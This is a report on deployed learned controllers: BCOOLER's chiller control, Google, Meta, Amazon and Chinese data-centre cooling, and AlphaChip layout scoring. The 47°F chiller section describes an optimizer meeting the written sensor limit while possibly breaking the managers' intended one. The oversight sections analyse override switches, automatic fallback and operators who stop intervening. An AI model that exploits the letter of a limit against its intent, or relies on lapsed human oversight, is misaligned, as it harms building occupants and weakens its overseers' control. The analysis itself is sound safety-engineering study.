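BCOOLER searched for a new action at every step, with about a minute to find one, instead of using a neural network to produce actions directly. With only four values for each continuous setting, the 12 parts of the action can combine in about 10 million ways. The program built up the combinations one part at a time and dropped those that broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000. Most of these were close to the current settings, with a few further away to allow larger changes.

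Ten neural networks then evaluated each candidate. They had the same design but started from different random weights and saw the training data in a different order. Each network made 25 predictions for the next 15 minutes. One was the plant's average power use, and the other 24 were the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor would reach. The average of the ten predictions, μ, served as the forecast, and their standard deviation, σ, served as a measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit *u*, a candidate stayed in the running only if

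$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$$

BCOOLER normally chose the remaining candidate with the lowest μ + σ for power. The table shows this with four invented candidates and a single limit of 45°F on the supply water.

| Candidate | Peak water temperature (μ, σ) | μ + σ | Power (μ, σ) | Power, μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.0°F, 0.2 | 43.2°F | 500 kW, 5 | 505 kW |
| B | 44.3°F, 0.3 | 44.6°F | 480 kW, 8 | 488 kW |
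| C | 44.7°F, 0.6 | 45.3°F | 470 kW, 10 | removed |
| D | 44.3°F, 0.3 | 44.6°F | 474 kW, 20 | 494 kW |

Candidate C has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit, but the filter removes it because the networks' temperature predictions differ too much. Candidate D has lower predicted power than B but ranks below B because its power prediction is less certain.

BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day of control. It then chose at random from the candidates that had passed the filter, giving better odds to those with a lower μ − σ, so greater uncertainty made a candidate more likely to be chosen. In the example, D becomes the most likely choice, at 454 kW against 472 kW for B. Exploration produced data about settings the plant had rarely used, and BCOOLER retrained every day on its growing record. Chervonyi and colleagues note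 that engineers have to negotiate the amount of exploration with the people running each facility, who usually want exploration to end early.

The filter protects the building only as far as the forecasts are right. The value σ measures how much ten networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The forecasts also stop after 15 minutes, so an action that would break a limit after 40 minutes can pass. These short forecasts were a problem for deciding how many chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, because of wear, so turning one off was safe only if the others would suffice for that long. The engineers therefore gave this decision to a hand-written rule instead of the learned model, although it is one of the plant's largest and appears among BCOOLER's 12 decisions. They also left the order in which chillers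 take turns out of the model's control, since it changes only every few weeks.

### Limits that were too tight or contradictory

Luo and colleagues report that facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but found it much harder to list every possible problem in advance. The managers had never needed such a list, because the old rules already contained their judgments as instructions about what to do. The team wrote the list for BCOOLER after long discussions with Trane and the managers, then found errors in it during live use.

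BCOOLER sometimes produced no action, and the engineers found that the constraints had removed every candidate. Luo and colleagues don't name the limits that clashed, but a simple example shows how this can happen. One rule might allow a chiller's setpoint to move by at most 1°F at a time, while another requires at least 44°F whenever the outside air is cool. If the weather turns cool while the setpoint is at 42°F, it can rise only to 43°F, so no setpoint satisfies both rules. Each rule is sensible on its own, and someone reading a list of 83 could easily miss the conflict.

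The engineers found other errors by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had not prohibited it. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. In these cases the written constraints were stricter than actual practice, so the team worked with Trane to relax them. Some sensors also caused problems by reporting in different units from those used in the constraints.

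Every specification error that Luo and colleagues describe in this part of their account made the limits too strict or inconsistent. The managers probably forgot some limits too, but a missing limit is harder to detect. A limit that is too tight can leave an empty list of candidates or block a sensible action, while a missing one shows up only when a person notices the agent doing something objectionable. The comparison with the old controller could also have helped find missing limits, since an action that the old rules would never take deserves a second look, but many of BCOOLER's useful actions were also of this kind. Relaxing a limit gives an energy optimizer more room, so the people who wanted savings had a reason to look for limits that were too tight, and the building's occupants depended on Trane and the managers to object when a change went too far.

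### Predictions that ignored the actions

The networks' forecasts had a more basic fault. When the engineers changed the proposed action but held the sensor readings fixed, the early model's predictions often did not change.

BCOOLER began with less than a year of records from the old rules, which always did the same thing in the same circumstances and never changed many of the settings. If a setpoint stays at 42°F for the whole record while power use rises and falls with the weather, a network can forecast power use from the weather alone with low error on the historical data, but it will be useless for deciding whether to move the setpoint to 43°F. Facebook's method of reweighting old decisions would not have helped, because it requires the old system to have sometimes taken the actions the new one would choose. Since all ten networks learned from the same record, they could all miss the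 effect of an action and still agree closely, so the filter's safety margin would not necessarily have caught the error.

The team wrote tests to check whether the model had learned relationships that cooling experts could state and that the plant's records confirmed. For example, running two chillers when the building needs little cooling wastes energy. In comparable weather, two chillers used more power than one when the load was about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts) and less when it was about 800 tons. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships. For each test, they took a recorded state, changed one part of the action, and compared the change the model predicted with the expected one.

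In one test, the chillers were at 42°F and the engineers moved the setpoint up or down by half a degree. Suppose the true effect of half a degree is 10 kW. A model that ignores the setpoint predicts no change and is wrong by the full 10 kW, however accurate its forecast of total power. As the number of tests grew, the team combined them into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average over relationships of}\; \frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{\text{typical size of the change}}$$

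The division puts temperatures, flows and power on a common scale. For power, the team chose the divisor by hand because the weather caused most of the variation. This score became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The engineers made two changes before the model passed the tests. First, they restricted what each part of the network could see. For example, the part that predicted a flow rate received only the flow setpoint and a few related measurements, so it could no longer rely on other sensors that happened to move with the flow. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted that to get a model that responded to actions. The new model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected power. The engineers then dropped all the data collected under the old rules and trained only on the data BCOOLER had collected, which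 was about a tenth as large. Luo and colleagues suggest that this worked because the number of pumps never varied independently of everything else in the old data.

Like the rest of the specification, the tests depended on what experts could state. The tests could catch a model that contradicted known facts about cooling, but they could not confirm a strategy the experts had not thought of. The expected values also came partly from the plant's history, so choosing the wrong hours for comparison could let a wrong answer pass.

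### A chiller at 47°F under a 45°F limit

One of BCOOLER's discoveries looked like a violation. The supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, and BCOOLER set a chiller to 47°F.

The limit on chilled water temperature applied to a master sensor in the pipe that carries the water to the building. Each chiller also had its own sensor, which its local controller used to reach the setpoint. The two sensors should read about the same, but the chiller's read 2°F higher, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water that the master sensor measured at 43°F, two degrees colder than necessary. The networks had learned this offset from the data, and BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. This saved energy because warmer chilled water takes less energy to make.

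The action complied with the written constraint, which applied to the master sensor, because that sensor read 45°F. An action constraint that capped the chiller's setpoint at 45°F would have been easier to enforce, since a program could have guaranteed it, but it would have kept the water at 43°F for no benefit.

Luo and colleagues do not say which sensor was wrong, so it is unclear whether what BCOOLER did was also correct for the building. If the master sensor was accurate, the water was at 45°F, and BCOOLER had removed an accidental waste of energy. If the chiller's sensor was accurate and the master sensor read 2°F low, the water was at 47°F, and BCOOLER was breaking the managers' intended limit while satisfying the written one. The agent's data would look the same in both cases, but an independent thermometer held against the pipe would have shown which sensor was accurate.

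Such errors do more harm under an optimizer. The old rules aimed for 45°F at the chiller and happened to leave two degrees to spare, so a master sensor that read slightly low would have done no harm. BCOOLER used up those two degrees to save energy. A master sensor that reads too low now lets the agent take the building past its real limit, while one that reads too high only reduces the savings. Luo and colleagues also show a chiller thermometer whose readings jumped when someone recalibrated it. If that happened to the chiller set at 47°F, the water would come out at 47°F by both thermometers, but the networks would keep predicting 45°F until they had learned from new data. Someone watching the plant would therefore have good reason to question a 47°F setpoint, even if it was correct at the time.

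### Savings at the two sites

Each trial lasted about three months. The old rules and BCOOLER controlled the cooling on alternate days, so that both operated under similar weather and demand. The analysts discarded data from the two hours after each changeover, when the plant was still settling. They sorted the remaining hours into groups with about the same outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site.

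This is a careful design by the standards of the field. Khabbazi and colleagues judge a building trial reliable if it compares the new controller with measurements of the old one, covers all or most of the building, and lasts at least a week. Of the papers they reviewed, 71% did not meet these criteria. In the trials that did, energy savings in commercial buildings averaged 15%, so BCOOLER's results are plausible and not exceptional. The results may understate what an ordinary building would gain, because engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the sites. Comparing hours of equal load also avoids crediting BCOOLER for simply cooling less. Cooling less would have lowered the plant's load, and the analysts would have compared those hours with other hours of low load.

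BCOOLER's average savings depend on the season. It saved more when the weather was cool and the load was low, since there are few ways to run a plant near full capacity. If it saved 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones, for example, the same agent would show an average of 8% in a trial with 30% mild hours and 12% in a trial with 70%. Both of BCOOLER's actual trials ran as the weather was changing between seasons, and Luo and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the savings would hold through the year. BCOOLER would probably save energy all year, but not necessarily the 9% or 13% measured in the trials. Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for either figure, which is normal in this field. Khabbazi and colleagues found confidence intervals in only 9% of papers.

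The energy figure may also leave out increases in energy use outside the plant. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) describes a simulated building in which a new controller runs the heating in one part. That part's bill falls by $1.83 over five days, but heat leaks into it from the rest of the building, where the bill rises by $1.21, so two-thirds of the apparent saving disappears. Heat moving between rooms is much less of a concern for BCOOLER, which ran central plants that served whole buildings. But its reward counted only the plant's energy. Warmer chilled water removes less heat and moisture from the air, so the building's fans may have to run harder, and Luo and colleagues give no figures for energy use outside the plant.

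The evidence on comfort is also indirect. Luo and colleagues infer that comfort stayed the same because BCOOLER respected the managers' limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. They do not report complaint records or occupant surveys. An average over a whole trial can also hide when a limit was broken. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares another learned controller with rules for a group of chillers at an Australian university. The learned controller produced more cooling per unit of electricity (8.81 units against 8.03), but it ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the rules did. These breaches were short and happened when little cooling was needed.

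It is also unclear which part of BCOOLER produced the savings. Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, could have helped show this, but each version would have had to run through a full range of weather, and three months was too short. During the trials, BCOOLER also retrained daily, engineers fixed software, and the program that passed its commands to the machines changed several times. Savings at one site grew over the trial, which could reflect better learning, the fixes or the arrival of autumn. Some of the gain might not have needed a learned controller, because the old rules kept the condenser water at one temperature, and an engineer who had seen BCOOLER's lower settings could have changed that number by hand.

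### Who could switch it on and off

By default, each plant ran on the old rules. BCOOLER could send recommendations at any time, but the building management system did not use them until an operator flipped a switch. Even then, the management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could change it before passing it to the machines.

Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if a software fault or conflicting limits kept it from producing an action. DeepMind's team and Trane could also each remove it by hand if they were uncomfortable with what it recommended, without having to show that it had broken a rule. The written list of limits was incomplete, so this let managers have the agent removed if they recognized a bad situation they had not thought to list, as long as someone was watching.

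After a manual removal, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again to put BCOOLER back, so DeepMind could stop its own agent but could not restart it alone. It is unclear from the published rules whether an automatic removal also required this. The rules also omit the size of the tolerated violations, which determines how far past a limit the building can go before anything happens.

BCOOLER was sometimes removed from control, and the engineers used these removals to find faulty data that the automatic checks had missed. Luo and colleagues do not report how many removals there were, or how the analysis treated the hours after a removal on days assigned to BCOOLER. If removals tended to happen in difficult conditions, the old rules would have handled some of the hardest hours on those days, and the savings would mainly reflect times when BCOOLER was working well.

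## How did people supervise learned cooling in data centres?

BCOOLER's algorithm came from an earlier system that Google used to cool its own data centres. In 2016, that system recommended cooling settings and operators carried them out. By 2018, it was changing the settings itself while operators watched. Meta, Amazon and a team of Chinese researchers have since divided the work between software and people in other ways.

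### From advice to direct control at Google

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks that learned from the records of thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), a standard measure of overhead:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{energy used by the whole building}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}}$$

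A PUE of 1.12 means that for every 100 kW the servers use, cooling, electrical losses and other overhead use another 12 kW. Additional neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check whether a recommendation would push the site past its operating limits.

In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.6% of the building's energy (1.8 kW out of every 112 kW). The published evidence is a chart of one "typical day", on which PUE fell when Google turned the recommendations on and rose again when it turned them off.

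PUE can improve while energy use rises, because meters usually count the fans inside the servers as computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kW for computing and 120 kW for everything else. Its cooling system then lets the air get warmer, which saves 10 kW, but the servers' fans speed up and use 20 kW more. PUE falls from 1.120 to 1.108, even though total power use rises from 1,120 kW to 1,130 kW. Temperature limits restrict how far this can go. Evans and Gao do not mention checking for this effect.

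Google moved to direct control because following the system's recommendations created too much work for operators. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned new practices from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The system that followed makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Peter Pellerzi, a Google engineer, says in the Google podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that people would lose their minds if they had to adjust the controls every two minutes.

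One of the new practices was to spread the cooling over more machines. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed uses an eighth of the power. Two fans at half speed therefore move about as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power. Real plants save less because machines also have fixed losses. Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* cites Jim Gao as saying that engineers had not thought of this measure, or of reducing the flow of water that carries heat out of the cooling system. Conventional practice was to increase the flow.

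### Eight safeguards and a narrow range

Every five minutes, the site sends a snapshot of its sensor readings to Google's cloud. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. Among the combinations that satisfy the safety constraints, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it back to the site. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that protect this loop.

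Two of the safeguards act before a command takes effect. Uncertainty estimation discards actions that the system is not confident about. Two-layer verification then checks the chosen action in the cloud against limits that the operators wrote, and again at the site against the local control system's own limits. A fault in the cloud software alone therefore can't push the plant past the local limits.

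While the system runs, the cloud and the plant communicate constantly. Gamble and Gao don't elaborate on this, but it is probably meant to catch a broken connection before the plant has run for long on settings chosen for earlier conditions. The system is also monitored continuously for violations of the safety constraints. If one occurs, automatic failover puts the plant into a "neutral state", with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The site's conventional rules serve as the backup controller. People can override anything the AI does, and operators can leave AI control at any time.

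Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or say how large a violation triggers the failover. When the system launched, Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, said a manager could watch it work, see its confidence in each proposed change, and step in.

Google also confined the software to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use. For example, if the plant could safely supply water at 42 to 55°F, the software might be limited to 45 to 50°F. A mistaken prediction then does less harm, because even the worst permitted setting is some way from a dangerous one. However, the software can't use an efficient setting outside the range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge this trade-off and state that Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They do not publish the range.

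### From 12% to 30%

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in kilowatts per ton, the power the plant needs for each ton of cooling, grew from 12% at the launch of direct control to around 30% nine months later. A plant that went from 0.50 to 0.35 kW per ton would have improved by 30%. This figure can't be compared with the 40% from 2016, which was a reduction in total cooling energy during a test of the earlier system.

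The baseline is the plants' performance before AI control. Unlike BCOOLER's alternating days, this doesn't separate the software's effect from that of repairs, new equipment or a change in the mix of sites. Google labels the line on its chart as a trailing twelve-month figure, which would even out the seasons, but direct control had been running for less than a year. The early part of the line must therefore include months before direct control or average over a shorter period.

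Over the same months, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to this growth. Their explanation is plausible, because Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, describes the system learning to make colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. But the system could also have improved because engineers kept fixing faults while the data accumulated.

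### Does Google's system count as reinforcement learning?

Neither of Google's two announcements about its cooling system uses the term "reinforcement learning". Rawat left the system out of the survey's deployments because it might be predictive control, but also writes that BCOOLER builds on earlier reinforcement learning for Google's data centres. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's.

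A predictive controller uses a model of the plant to forecast the results of possible actions over a fixed period, takes the action with the best forecast, and repeats the process with new readings. Google's system and BCOOLER both work this way. Either could count as RL if its model keeps learning from the results of the controller's own choices. Google's 2016 networks learned from historical records. By mid-2018, the training data probably included months of the software's own decisions, so the later system would qualify under this definition. A stricter definition requires the system to estimate the long-run return of a policy, and the public accounts do not establish whether it does.

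Sources disagree about which cooling systems count as reinforcement learning. Meta lists a 2018 paper by Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, among reinforcement learning approaches. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes the same paper as conventional industrial control. People supervising such a system have the same work under either label, because the software still searches for low energy use with a learned model that may be wrong.

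### One airflow setting at Meta

Meta gave its learned controller a much smaller task. Its data centres cool servers with outside air, which they warm with server exhaust or cool with a mist of water as needed. Fans then push the air into the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw it. The air must stay between 65 and 85°F and between 13 and 80% relative humidity. Separate control loops handle temperature, humidity and airflow, and the RL policy sets only the airflow. Meta chose airflow because, with the other limits fixed, it largely determines how much energy the fans use and how much water the site evaporates.

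Meta trained the policy in a simulator because it feared that a policy learning on live equipment could overheat the equipment. The simulator models the building's geometry, materials and machinery. Training starts from a recorded state of the data centre. The agent tries different airflows, and the simulator predicts the conditions and reward that each would produce. The training software keeps the highest-scoring choices and uses them as examples for the policy. The policy is meant to save energy and water while either limiting the rise in cold-aisle temperature or keeping the air pressure higher in the cold aisle than in the hot one, which stops exhaust air from leaking back.

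Engineers can use a simulator to train a policy for weather that a site has never had, or for a new building with no records, but in those cases they have no measurements to check the simulator against. Zhan and colleagues argue that simulators of data-centre cooling always differ from the real thing and that policies trained in them can hardly be deployed. Meta did deploy such a policy in a pilot, but the policy chose only one setting, whereas Zhan and colleagues were controlling up to 22.

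The pilot began in 2021 in one data-centre region, where the policy directly controlled the airflow setpoint. Over about two years, it reduced supply-fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures never went out of specification. If fan power varies with the cube of airflow, a 20% saving requires only about 7% less air, since 0.93 cubed is about 0.80. The 20% figure covers only the supply fans, and Meta does not report whether the servers' own fans had to work harder.

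Meta says it is extending the method to its existing data centres and to new ones designed for AI. Its account does not mention a fallback, an override or how operators supervise the system.

### Amazon's operators type in the settings

Amazon's published system still only gives advice. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes software for more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units at over 200 sites. The paper covers buildings in general and does not mention data centres. Each unit has an economizer, a damper that lets in outdoor air when it is cool and dry enough to replace mechanical cooling. Every hour, the agent recommends an upper limit for the outdoor air's temperature, between 40 and 75°F, and another for its heat content (including the heat held in moisture), between 20 and 30 BTU per pound. If the air exceeds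 either limit, the damper closes to a minimum opening of 10%.

Building operators see the recommended limits and potential savings on a web page, and enter the limits by hand. Cui and colleagues explain that the software does not change the limits itself because the connection it would need would also give it access to settings that could disable a unit completely, and because people did not yet trust a new and complicated algorithm. The researchers expected operators to check less and less by hand once the security problem was solved.

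With about 50 units per site, hourly recommendations come to roughly 1,200 pairs of numbers a day. Operators are unlikely to type in all of them, so they probably leave many unused or keep a setting in place for much longer than an hour. Google's operators had objected to this kind of work. Cui and colleagues don't report how many recommendations the operators used.

The only performance figure is a 5% reduction in average power, calculated from one month of historical data from a single unit. Amazon redacted the live results as proprietary, but estimated annual savings of more than $250,000 against a running cost of up to $50,000. Cui and colleagues concede that the problem doesn't need RL, because each hour's choice can be made on its own.

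Their written reward contains an apparent slip:

$$\text{reward} = (H_{\text{mixed}} - H_{\text{supply}}) \times \text{airflow} \times \frac{4.5}{100{,}000}$$

Here *H* is heat content, so the expression in brackets is the heat that the unit must remove from each pound of air. An agent that maximized this number would choose the settings that needed the most cooling. The trained agent saved power in the test, so the software probably had the minus sign missing from the paper. No safety constraint would catch an error like this in a live system, because a building can stay comfortable while wasting energy.

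### Offline RL in a working server room

Zhan and colleagues (in a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference) tested a cooling policy throughout 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The servers ran a large video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over pipes of chilled water. The policy set a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit every five minutes. It learned offline from 15 to 20 months of records of the existing controllers' operation, without a simulator or experiments on the cooling system.

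Their reward mixes energy with temperature:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1 \sum f^3 - \beta_2 \sum \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_c-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3 \sum o - \beta_4 \sum \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_l-\rho_L}\big)$$

The first sum covers the fan speeds *f*, which are cubed because fan power rises with the cube of speed, and the third covers the valve openings *o*. The other two penalize warm air in the cold aisles (*T_c*) and warm air leaving the cooling units (*T_l*), relative to the limits ρ. The constant *r₀* only keeps the total positive. With a cold-aisle limit of 25°C, a sensor reading of 23°C adds 0.13 to its sum, 25°C adds 0.69 and 27°C adds 2.13. The penalty begins below the limit and grows by about one per degree above it, but no temperature is forbidden.

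BCOOLER's engineers had avoided penalties like these because building managers couldn't supply the weights. Zhan and colleagues calculated the weights from the records instead, dividing each sum by its historical average so that all four had similar sizes. If the aisles had normally stayed at 22°C, the temperature penalty would average 1 at that temperature and reach about 14 if every sensor rose to 25°C, while the whole fan term would average 1. The temperature penalty would be weaker in a room that had often run hot, even though its servers would be no more tolerant of heat. On a test rig with 22 servers, the team multiplied the cold-aisle weight by 5 and by 10. The aisle stayed within its limit in every run, and energy use changed little.

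The data centre's operator expanded the trial in stages, allowing the policy to run only four units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of them.

| Units under the policy | Length of runs | Saving, room A | Saving, room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 to 7.5 hours | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 6 days | 16% | 16% |
| All | 1 day (A), 2.3 days (B) | 21% | 20% |

The savings are reductions in the cooling units' energy use as a share of the servers'. In room A, they come to about 5 kW against a server load of more than 550 kW. The comparison periods for the old controllers were a few hours in early May, while the runs with all units took place in October and November, so part of the difference between rows could be seasonal. The policy also performed better at every level of server load in a separate pair of 14-day runs in room B, where it controlled four units.

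The policy generally ran the fans slower and opened the valves a little further, which could have shifted energy use to the chillers outside the room. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the arriving water stayed about the same when the policy took over all the units. They did not measure the chillers' energy directly, but Google and Meta published no comparable check. The cold aisles also became slightly cooler in a two-day comparison, so the better ratio is unlikely to have come from warmer air making the servers' fans work harder.

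Over more than 2,000 hours, the team observed no violation of the safety limits. This is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence about rare ones. If violations occurred at random once every 667 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance of observing none in 2,000 hours. In the runs with four or six units, the old controllers also continued to run the remaining units and could compensate for a mistake. The main comparison includes only about 79 hours without that protection.

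Before letting a policy control the cooling, the team evaluated it on past data and inspected its proposed actions without carrying them out. In operation, the software averaged each action with the previous four to prevent jumps. This smoothing slows the response in an emergency. If the fans are at 50% and the policy suddenly calls for 100%, the command goes to 60% at once and reaches 100% only 20 minutes later. The team was also cautious about trying other algorithms on real servers. On the test rig, two other RL methods saved energy but let the cold aisle exceed its limit.

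### Would anyone use the override?

Automatic checks handle violations of the written limits, so operators are left to catch the problems that nobody listed, which are the hardest to recognize. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand rather than eliminate the problems with its human operators, and discussed the common practice of leaving operators responsible for abnormal conditions. A summary of the paper on andrewclark.super.site quotes Bainbridge's remark that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial. Most of the operator's remaining work is monitoring, but the operator may suddenly have to take control when something fails.

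Google's design removes part of this difficulty. When operators switch off AI control, the plant returns to its older rules and they don't have to run the chillers by hand, so lost manual skill matters less than it would in many factories. Operators still have to recognize that something is wrong, and the older rules still have to suit the plant, which may have changed since they were last used.

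Bad decisions are hard to recognise because the software's good decisions can also look like mistakes. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the AI changed a plant's settings in a way that seemed counterintuitive to the operators. After looking more closely, they concluded that the changes were needed to save energy in those conditions. Pellerzi describes watching the system turn down a chiller for no apparent reason. It had used a weather forecast for two hours ahead and calculated that running the fans and pumps slightly faster would give the same cooling for less power.

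In both stories the software was right, and experiences like these teach operators to wait. Suppose that 99 out of 100 strange-looking decisions are sound. Operators who stop all of them give up savings 99 times to prevent one error. They will probably soon stop intervening, and then the error will get through. A confidence display helps if it shows low confidence in the wrong decision, but it can also show high confidence in one.

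Google's handbook on running large computing services argues that it makes no sense to have a person repeatedly press a button to let an automated system continue. The passage is about tasks such as redirecting traffic from failed computers, where software reacts faster than people. Because automation sometimes makes a bad situation worse, the handbook also recommends confining it to well-defined tasks. The narrow operating range applies the same idea to cooling, and it works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

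A record of interventions would help to show what the human part of the supervision contributes. The companies have published very little of this.

| System | Who applies the settings | What the published account says about interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators | No figure for how much of the advice they followed |
| Google, 2018 | Software | Override always available, no count of its use |
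| Meta | Software | No mention of overrides |
| Amazon | Operators | Operators review the advice, no acceptance rate |
| Chinese data centre | Software | No count of takeovers |

None of these accounts reports overheating in a production data centre under a learned controller. The people who built the systems wrote them, and most cover a pilot or the first months of use. A count of zero overrides could mean either that the software made no serious mistakes or that the operators had stopped looking for them.

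Individual operators would get little practice from a modest number of overrides. If a site left AI control once every 1,000 hours and five crews shared the shifts equally, each crew would do it about once every seven months. Pellerzi describes how Google rehearses another rarely used procedure, refuelling the emergency generators. Engineers had calculated how often a 7,200-gallon truck would have to arrive. A rehearsal under emergency conditions showed that the truck could pump only 300 gallons a minute, so unloading alone took 24 minutes, and the engineers had not allowed for connecting the hoses or getting the truck through the security gate. Google also shuts off real equipment to check that its services keep running. Similar tests could show whether a cooling plant settles safely when operators leave AI control on a hot afternoon, and whether operators notice a bad setting that a colleague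 has deliberately entered. Pellerzi does not mention either kind of test for the cooling software.

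## What was Google's chip layout system asked to optimize, and who checked the layouts?

AlphaChip is a reinforcement learning system that proposes layouts for Google's chips, including its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which run AI models. Each layout is a file that engineers can test for as long as they like before a factory makes the chip, whereas operators have to judge a cooling controller while it runs. Testing the layout first is important because nobody can move a component once the chip is made.

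### Placing a few hundred large components

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks. A block can hold a few hundred macros (large ready-made components such as memories) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates). A netlist records which components are connected. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go, and the cells and wires then have to fit around them. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports that shuffling same-sized macros in a finished layout of a four-core processor made the wires 34% longer and raised power use by 6.5%.

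*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 preprint by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, first described the method. The agent places macros on a grid of roughly 30 by 30 squares, one at a time and largest first. Before each move it receives the netlist, the positions filled so far and the macro to place next. After the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters. It pulls connected clusters together as if by springs and pushes overlapping ones apart. The agent then receives one reward for the whole layout, as YouTube's video controller did for a whole video.

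AlphaChip trains on earlier blocks, 20 of them in the preprint's main results, and then for a few more hours on the new block. Before that, the part of the network that processes the netlist learned to predict the scores of 10,000 finished layouts.

### A score that takes milliseconds

The chip's designers want low power use, a small area and good timing, which means that every signal arrives within its clock cycle. A commercial design tool can estimate all of this, but it takes many hours per layout, sometimes over a day, and Mirhoseini and colleagues say training needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 layouts would take 114 years on one machine. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021), from a separate team, gives the same reason for using a substitute for the tool's estimates.

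The researchers first had the system optimize a substitute measure, a simple estimate of wire length that academic papers commonly report. Anna Goldie recalls in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that the TPU engineers were rather angry to see results on a number they did not care about. Sequoia is an investor in the company she later founded with Azalia Mirhoseini. The engineers cared about routed wires, congestion, timing violations, power and area. The researchers then worked with them on fast approximations, and a TPU engineer wrote the one for congestion.

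The proxy cost that came out of this work has three parts, and the reward is the cost with a minus sign:

$$\text{cost} = \text{wirelength} + \lambda \times \text{congestion} + \gamma \times \text{density}$$

Wirelength is the same academic estimate as before, which takes the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle containing each group of connected points. It matters because shorter wires generally carry signals faster and use less power. Congestion measures how much of the available wiring space the wires and macros use in the most crowded squares, and density measures how full the fullest squares are.

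The published weights vary widely. The preprint set λ to 0.01 and had no density term. According to Cheng and colleagues, the 2021 article in *Nature* gives 0.01 for both congestion and density, while the code Google released uses 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. Google engineers advised Cheng's team to use 0.5 for both.

### Two layouts that change places

Results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised with newer experiments) show the effect of the weights. The table compares two layouts of the four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process, one from AlphaChip, starting from Google's pre-trained model, and one from a human expert. The totals for weights of 0.01 are calculated from the published parts. Lower is better in every row.

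| | AlphaChip layout | Human layout |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength cost | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Congestion cost | 1.053 | 1.260 |
| Density cost | 0.755 | 1.158 |
| **Proxy cost, both weights 0.5** | **0.970** | 1.263 |
| **Proxy cost, both weights 0.01** | 0.084 | **0.078** |
| Wire after routing | 33.2 m | 25.9 m |
| Power | 4.57 W | 4.47 W |
| Total timing violation | 1,487 ns | 322 ns |

When congestion and density are each weighted at 0.5, wirelength makes up only 7% of the AlphaChip layout's cost, so the comparison depends mostly on congestion and density, and the AlphaChip layout has the lower cost. With weights of 0.01, wirelength makes up 79% and the human layout has the lower cost. The order switches when both weights are about 0.02. The commercial tool routed both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules, and its results were better for the human layout on every final measure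 in the table.

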